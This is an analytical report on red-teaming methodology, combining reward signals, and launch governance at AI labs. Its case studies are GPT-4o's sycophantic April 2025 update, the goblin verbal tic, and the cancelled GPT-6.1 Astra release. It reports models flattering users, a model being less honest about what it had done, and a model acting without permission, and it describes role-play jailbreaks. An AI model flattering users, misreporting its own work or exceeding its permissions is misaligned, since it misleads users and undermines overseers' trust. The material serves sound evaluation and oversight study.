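The dataset was also less varied than its size suggested. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Nobody asked the models to write malicious code, although their training data included code. Anthropic's staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, but the released data contained no examples of it.

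### Deciding what counts as success

Researchers usually summarize red-team results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on an automatic evaluator to determine what was harmful.

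To see how much the choice of evaluator matters, the researchers attacked two older versions of Meta's Llama and ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers. One of them also labeled every answer by hand.

| Who judged | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| A classifier from the HarmBench test | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

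A developer using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 3 was safer, although that difference could be due to chance, and one using the moderation tool would conclude the reverse. Some of the disagreement came from errors by the tools. For example, the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and the HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews.

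The eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher counted as successful attacks. All eight agreed on the other 928, or 89%, but almost all of these were attacks that had obviously failed.

Some disagreements were about what counts as success. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The story met the request, but nobody would believe it. The researcher counted fake news as a success only if it was plausible enough to do harm, but counted any set of steps for weapons or hacking, even if they wouldn't work. That policy is reasonable, but another company could reasonably choose a different one.

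The reported success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one evaluator scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Whoever sets the cutoff can reduce the reported rate by more than two-thirds without changing the model. A developer should choose the cutoff before seeing the results, and the person who chooses it shouldn't be the person waiting to launch the model.

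A low success rate in red-teaming can also mean that the testers did a poor job. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends encouraging companies to find and fix risks instead of rewarding those that report the fewest failures.

### Records that someone else can use

AI tools now help write attacks, judge answers and draft reports, which makes red-team records harder to interpret. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% without AI tools to 14.2% with them.

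The tool that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 attempts made with AI help, and the students recorded the same type of failure for 264 of those. But another model, reading the students' written conclusions, counted only 51 successful attacks. Perhaps many students recorded the type of failure they had been trying to cause. An engineer who selected training examples by failure type would get about five times as many as one who used the students' conclusions.

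The students also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. A record with a person's name on it may therefore contain very little of that person's judgment. Park and colleagues recommend saving the whole conversation, the version of every model involved, and a note of what the AI tools produced and what the tester changed. The data manager should also mark whether a record is for training or testing, because people will forget which it was for within a few months.

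### Keeping training examples out of the test

Suppose a developer has 1,000 successful attacks, trains its model to resist 800 of them, and holds back the other 200. After training, 2% of the 800 still work, compared with 25% of the 200. The 25% is a much better guide to how the model will handle new attacks of the same kind. Testing all 1,000 together gives 6.6%, which makes the model look far safer than it is.

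When a developer splits red-team records into training and test sets, it should keep all the attacks from one template, and preferably from one tester or method, in the same set. A random split would separate them. If a crowdworker writes 50 attacks from one template and 80% of records go to training, about 40 of the 50 will be in the training set and ten in the test set. Those ten will be nearly the same as attacks the model was trained on.

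A red-team test is also less independent when the model that scores it was used in training. Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model on workers' choices about which replies were more harmful, used it to train their RLHF models, and then used it to score those models under attack. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack by that score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The larger models may have been safer, but the favorable result came from the measure they had been trained to maximize, as the researchers acknowledged in a footnote. Collecting new attacks couldn't solve this problem, because the same reward model would score them.

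Using a secret test set to choose between models makes the winner's score too optimistic, even if nobody trained on the test. Suppose ten versions of a model each fail on 5% of attacks overall, and a team tests them all on the same 200 secret attacks and picks the best. By luck alone, the winner will typically fail on only about 3% of those attacks. The team needs a fresh set of attacks for the final measurement.

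Someone outside the training team should control access to the test set and be able to refuse requests for it. In Anthropic's advertisement for a computer-use data manager, one person builds systems to both collect and evaluate adversarial data. This can work if someone else controls access to the test items, but a manager who is short of training examples will be tempted to use test items for training.

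The separation can't be absolute. If a secret test item reveals something dangerous, the developer has to fix the problem, and the engineers will need to see the item. The keeper should then remove it from the independent test and have the red team write a replacement. The old item is still useful for checking that the failure doesn't come back.

### Confirming that a fix worked

The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed saw red teaming as part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. One wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions."

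A single failed replay is weak evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed, because models can answer the same request differently each time. If an attack works 10% of the time, one replay will fail 90% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 29 replays to bring the chance that they all fail without a fix below 5%.

Even then, the engineers may have blocked only that exact wording. The red team should try new versions of the attack, and someone should check that the model still answers similar harmless requests. A model that avoids writing a fake story about a bank collapse by refusing to discuss banks can't help someone open an account. In Anthropic's project, the models that were hardest to attack generated 16 replies and kept the ones the reward model scored as least harmful. The researchers thought these models resisted attacks partly by being evasive.

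The evaluator has to stay the same too. If the developer upgrades its AI rater between the two tests, a drop in failures could mean that the model is safer or that the new rater misses more failures. Running the new rater on the old answers would help distinguish the two.

### The people who do the attacking

The people who produce red-team data may have good reasons to do the job badly. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which the researchers calculated was at least California's minimum wage. But paying by the set rewarded speed, and the template of insults was a quick way to finish one. Paying by the hour, or paying extra for finding a new kind of failure, would probably have produced more varied attacks.

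The work can also be upsetting in ways that rating ordinary answers isn't. A red-teamer may spend the day thinking like a harasser or a trafficker. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn of "moral injury," the distress of violating one's moral code. Their essay draws partly on research about content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and "de-roling," deliberately stepping out of character after a session.

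Anthropic's workers mostly said they enjoyed the task. They could choose topics they felt able to handle and stop if they hated the work, so the people who answered the surveys were probably the ones who minded it least. Gillespie and colleagues similarly criticize organizers who judged a public event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists.

Letting people avoid distressing topics is humane, but it may leave gaps in the data. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects in the attacks that Anthropic's reviewers categorized. A developer that needs to test these areas should hire specialists and support them properly, instead of relying on crowdworkers to volunteer. Automation can reduce how much of this material people have to read, though Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will then neglect the people who still have to read it.

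### Independent testers and people who can act

A red team that reports to the head of model training may hesitate to deliver bad news just before a launch. Employees may also be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. These are good reasons to put the team elsewhere in the company, or to bring in outsiders. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees suggested that governments and foundations help pay outside testers, so that the testers don't depend on the developer for money.

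But outsiders know less about how the model works and where to look for weaknesses. Singh and colleagues describe red teaming as a balance between "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance," a phrase from the writer Micah Zenko. Testers can be so close to a company that they stop questioning its assumptions, or so far from it that nobody there uses their findings.

Confidentiality agreements can make this worse. Some testers under contract told Singh and colleagues that they had kept a safety problem from the company that hired them. They wanted to write about it publicly, and feared that doing so would breach their agreement if they had told the company first. A company could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a date after which testers may publish.

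Companies may not act on the findings that do reach them. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft but didn't use internal information for their essay, write that it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts about its GPT-4o update and launched it anyway.

The four practitioners in Park and colleagues' study, who all worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, divide the follow-up by role. The platform isn't a leading model developer and may not be typical. A governance manager owns the red-teaming protocols and regularly reviews whether the company's controls are still current. A compliance lead tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A research scientist chooses areas of concern for the red team, and a risk lead classifies how severe the failures are.

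This division is sensible, but none of those duties includes changing the model. When the governance manager saw the most common type of failure in the students' data, she asked whether the model was at fault or the system lacked a filter. The answer determines who can fix the problem, because a company that uses another developer's model may be able to add a filter but not retrain it. A ticket sent to the wrong team could therefore stay open indefinitely.

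On balance, the red team should be independent when it judges success, guards the test set and confirms fixes, because wanting a good result does the most damage at those steps. It should work closely with the training team to understand failures. Each serious finding needs a named person who can get it fixed or accept the risk in writing. A developer could check its arrangements by picking 20 serious findings from the past year and asking who decided what to do about each one and whether anyone tried the attack again.

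## Combining feedback signals and approving a release

Annotators' choices, AI ratings, red-team records and users' clicks can all feed into the same training run. But reinforcement learning adjusts a model using one number per answer, so a developer with several reward signals has to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply each signal by a weight and add the results. Whoever sets those weights has much of the power to decide how feedback data is used in training.

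### How several scores become one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of their business plan. A frank answer points out that the rent will cost more than the shop is likely to earn. A flattering answer calls the plan brilliant. The developer scores both answers with a main reward signal, which reflects its annotators' preferences and written rules, and with a second signal that reflects user feedback. If the main signal has a share $w$ of the weight, the total reward for an answer $y$ is

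$$r(y) = w\, r_{\text{main}}(y) + (1-w)\, r_{\text{user}}(y)$$

The main signal gives the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4. User feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favors the frank answer when the main signal has 80% of the weight and the flattering answer when it has less than 50%, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same.

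The weights can be misleading. If an engineer puts user feedback on a scale three times as wide, so that the two answers score 0.9 and 2.7, their order switches when the main signal has 75% of the weight instead of 50%. A main signal with 70% of the weight would look dominant in the settings, but the answer favored by user feedback would still rank first.

Several small changes can also combine to reverse which answer the model favors, even when no single change would. Suppose the frank answer starts 0.6 ahead of the flattering one, and three teams each propose a change that would cut that lead by 0.25. The frank answer would still lead by 0.35 after any one change and by 0.10 after any two, but the flattering answer would lead by 0.15 after all three. In the idealized formula from the pumpkin example, with $\beta = 10$ and two answers that start out equally likely, the model would give the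 frank answer 97% of the time after one change, 73% after two and 18% after all three.

Each team could honestly report that its own change was fine. The effects of real changes don't add up this neatly, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. A developer can still test the final combination and, if something looks wrong, retrain the model with one change left out at a time. Someone has to be responsible for the combined result as well as for each change.

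### Users' clicks as training data

User ratings are useful because they come from people with real problems, who may know things an annotator doesn't, such as whether the suggested code ran. They also arrive in enormous numbers and cost almost nothing. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down especially useful because it usually means something went wrong.

A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) admits to having long wondered who regularly clicks it. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a user who asks about their own business plan is a poor judge of whether it is brilliant. An annotator with no stake in the business might prefer the frank answer, though annotators have shared biases of their own.

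ChatGPT also collects preference data by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI called training on them "local user preference optimization," or LUPO. People involved in the training said LUPO was a large part of why users liked GPT-4o so much. But early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

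The engineers kept using the signals in later updates because the model was so popular. Some employees had warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe. Apparently, those employees could give input on how the data was used but had no authority to limit its use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind is the April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. According to its post-mortem, it often tested many small training changes independently for each update and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

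OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of checks:

- automated tests of math, coding, personality and general usefulness;
- conversations with expert testers, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks";
- safety tests, some of which could block a launch;
- a trial with a small number of users, in which OpenAI measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also had tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

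For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that employees later called HH clearly won the user trial. People preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

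Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong. One member said the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that some felt the model was "slightly" off. The difference matters because a vague feeling is easier to overrule than a specific problem. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was left out of the formal test results. In that case, the people approving the launch may have seen a weaker warning than the testers meant to give.

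OpenAI chose its favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, finishing on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

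The earlier version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that the last couple of updates were too "sycophant-y," and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it. Combining many changes into one update made the update hard to test and the flattery hard to remove without losing the improvements.

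### What the user trial could and could not show

The trial partly measured what OpenAI had trained HH to do, so it was less independent evidence of HH's quality than it seemed. OpenAI had rewarded answers that users would give a thumbs-up, and then counted thumbs-ups in the trial. A model that had learned to flatter users into clicking thumbs-up would do well in both training and the trial. Anthropic had a similar problem when it scored its red-team results with a reward model it had used in training.

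Averages also hide rare harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. In a trial with 100,000 people, it would be about 70, too few to change the average rating much even if all of them had a terrible experience.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. HH did well on daily return visits, which seem like a longer-term measure than clicks. But in a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more,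 so this doesn't show that heavy use hurt them, but it does mean a rising return rate isn't good evidence that users are better off.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what went into HH and blamed the sycophancy on too much weight given to exchanges that users liked. Neither source mentions retraining the model with the old weighting to see whether the sycophancy went away. The explanation is plausible, and the invented business plan shows how it could work, but the evidence for it is the company's own account.

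Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves the simplest one. That is too strong, since the weights on the rewards can prevent it, but flattering someone is easier than being right. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

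These explanations cover how the model became sycophantic, but not why OpenAI released it. The most important reason for the release is probably that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could have adapted an existing method. A bad score would have given the people deciding on the launch a result to weigh against the other metrics. The missing test was also partly an ownership problem. The Model Spec contained the rule against sycophancy, but apparently nobody had both the job of turning each rule into a launch test and the authority to insist on it.

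Lambert emphasizes the culture of AI research. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so a model with hundreds of good results and a few uneasy testers looks ready to launch. People can reach that conclusion in good faith, and a tester's unease is often a false alarm because weird models are common.

The commercial explanation is more disputed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Lambert had written in May that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar" for the leading behavior trainers at AI companies, and that people were mistaking a training error for malice. Both could be right, because those who train a model's behavior and those who approve its launch may care about different measures. Nobody has published a message showing that OpenAI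 launched HH to keep people on the site longer. But the return rate was one of the results in HH's favor, so it was hard to separate commercial success from evidence of quality.

Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly shortened its safety testing. This might explain why the sycophancy test wasn't ready, but it isn't enough to explain the launch, because the remaining testers did notice the problem.

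OpenAI's Model Behavior team could object to the launch but evidently couldn't stop it, though this is an inference about how the company is organized. OpenAI hasn't named the person who approved the update, and Georgetown Law lists who was accountable for authorizing it as an unanswered question.

A veto for the Model Behavior team might have kept HH from the public, but GG had launched a month earlier and was sycophantic too. It isn't known whether the team objected to GG. An absolute veto could also block harmless changes if testers often worry about them. It might be better for a specific objection to pause the launch until someone tests for that fault. For HH, a few people could have written 200 prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs, compared its answers with the older model's, and probably had a result within days.

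### Moving the Model Behavior team

In August 2025, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training group. *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News, describes a memo from chief research officer Mark Chen. The team of about 14 researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, moved to other work.

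The move could make the team more effective. People who can recognize flattery would work next to the people who choose the reward signals, and could object before training instead of a few days before launch. If they had helped set the weight on users' clicks, HH might never have been trained.

It could also make the team less independent. When the team tells its boss that a model isn't ready, it is now criticizing the work of the boss's own group. A red team that reports to the head of model training has the same problem. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping a few testers outside Post Training, but it hasn't said whether it did.

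An undated OpenAI job posting for work on the personality of its agents suggests that the combined role is broad. The company wants someone who can explain from user feedback why one response feels thoughtful and another doesn't, fix the problem through data, training, tests or product changes, and work with the human-data teams. That person could trace an agent's bad habit from a user complaint back to a reward signal. The role as posted doesn't include the authority to stop a launch.

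### The goblins' path through training

The goblin case began after the reorganization. It shows that a habit can be hard to trace even when nobody is arguing about whether to launch. This one was traced to the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality.

OpenAI says the first clear sign that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word seemed common enough to worry about.

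Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI sorted them by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as an average response without the setting. The models were therefore unlikely to have merely picked up a trend from the internet, which should have affected all the personalities.

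OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare training answers that contained the words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out, favoring the creature answers in 76.2% of datasets, though that figure doesn't measure how large the difference was. OpenAI also found that mentions of goblins increased during training at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, which is good evidence that the habit was spreading beyond the setting that rewarded it.

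Reused answers probably helped it spread further. A model that gets rewarded for playful metaphors produces more goblins, the developer selects some of its answers as examples for further training, and the next version learns from them. If each round made goblins 1.5 times as common, four rounds would make them about five times as common. OpenAI found many goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

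OpenAI hasn't reported how much of the habit came from those examples and how much from the reward, since it didn't describe a model trained with only one of them. Removing the Nerdy personality wasn't enough to end the habit, because GPT-5.5 never had that setting and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the setting in March 2026 and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins.

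### Who could have seen the whole path

To stop the goblins earlier, someone would have needed to connect four pieces of information. OpenAI says all four existed, but the last column of this table is a guess about who would normally have had each one.

| What someone had to know | Where to find it | Who probably had it |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins clustered in Nerdy responses | ChatGPT conversations, sorted by setting | Product analysts |
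| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | Scores recorded during training | The engineers who built or ran the reward |
| Old answers with goblins had become training examples | Records of where the fine-tuning data came from | Whoever assembled that data |
| GPT-5.5 was about to start training | The training schedule | Post-training managers |

OpenAI's researchers eventually examined the first three together, so company secrecy between teams probably didn't make this impossible. More likely, nobody was responsible for investigating a small oddity until its cause was found. The November check measured how common the words were. If someone had also sorted them by personality, they might have found the cause before GPT-5.5 began training, although the pattern may have been weaker then.

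A missing test explains the goblins less well than it explained the sycophancy, because OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but nobody would have thought to write one about goblins. A general check could have caught them by comparing how often each new model and its predecessor use every word, then identifying which reward signals favor the words that have become more common. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing behavior, which may be its best result.

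Haste may have contributed, since OpenAI had begun training a new model before it understood a flaw in the current one. This is ordinary practice in an industry that releases models every few months, and delaying an expensive training run over a few mentions of goblins would have been hard to justify. A delay would be easier to justify if the developer didn't yet know whether a spreading habit was harmless.

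In the GPT-4o case, the relevant information was also split among different groups. The engineers knew they had added a reward based on users' clicks, the trial's analysts knew that users were clicking and returning more, and the Model Behavior team knew that the model's responses were gushing. Anyone who knew all three facts should have suspected flattery. OpenAI hasn't said whether the testers knew about the new reward.

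### The launch promises and what came of them

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions would be enough evidence, even if the user trial looked good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, try letting volunteers test some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

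Commercial pressure soon tested these promises. Some users found GPT-5, the safer model released in August 2025, cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in December, which the chief operating officer said would make the company focus. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

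This isn't necessarily a broken promise, because a person can be warm without agreeing to everything, and letting users choose a tone means the company doesn't have to impose one on everybody. But users also found GPT-5.1 oddly familiar, so the company was still struggling to get the balance right.

OpenAI built more tests, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October update, which it says reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. It published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after releasing the update, so the public couldn't have used the results to question the launch.

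OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, even from use inside the company. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious warning signs as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests mostly concern agents that deceive users or exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and alignment. They include tests of deception and of conversations about mental health, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. The mental health tests may cover some of it, but they would be less likely to catch a model that praises every business plan.

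The clearest evidence that OpenAI kept its main promise is that it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks alone. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

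In April 2025, OpenAI used tests for deception mainly to track progress. It has now given up a more capable model, weeks before the planned launch, partly because of deception. This substantial change is hard to explain as a commercial decision, although a summer of reports about misbehaving AI agents had made releasing a bad model riskier.

The cancellation doesn't settle whether OpenAI would now listen to its testers in a case like HH. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on formal tests, which supported the researchers' case, while HH had good results but uneasy testers. OpenAI promised to treat problems like HH's as possible grounds for blocking a launch even when the results are good, but no public example shows it blocking one in that situation. Employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction and went ahead. That was reasonable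 for goblins, and the promise didn't require OpenAI to block every such launch.

OpenAI has also been more open about at least one smaller release. In April 2025, it released a personality change to hundreds of millions of people with hardly any notes. For an October update to two existing models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety results on deception, mental health and errors that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the canceled release, also covers deception.

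It is less clear who can block a launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to Zeff, but the reports attribute it to the company rather than to a person or committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

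If OpenAI did divide the work, each team would need to know whether its objection alone can stop a release or someone else can overrule it. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing, with each set of safety results, any objections from its hands-on testers and the name or title of the person who decided to launch anyway.
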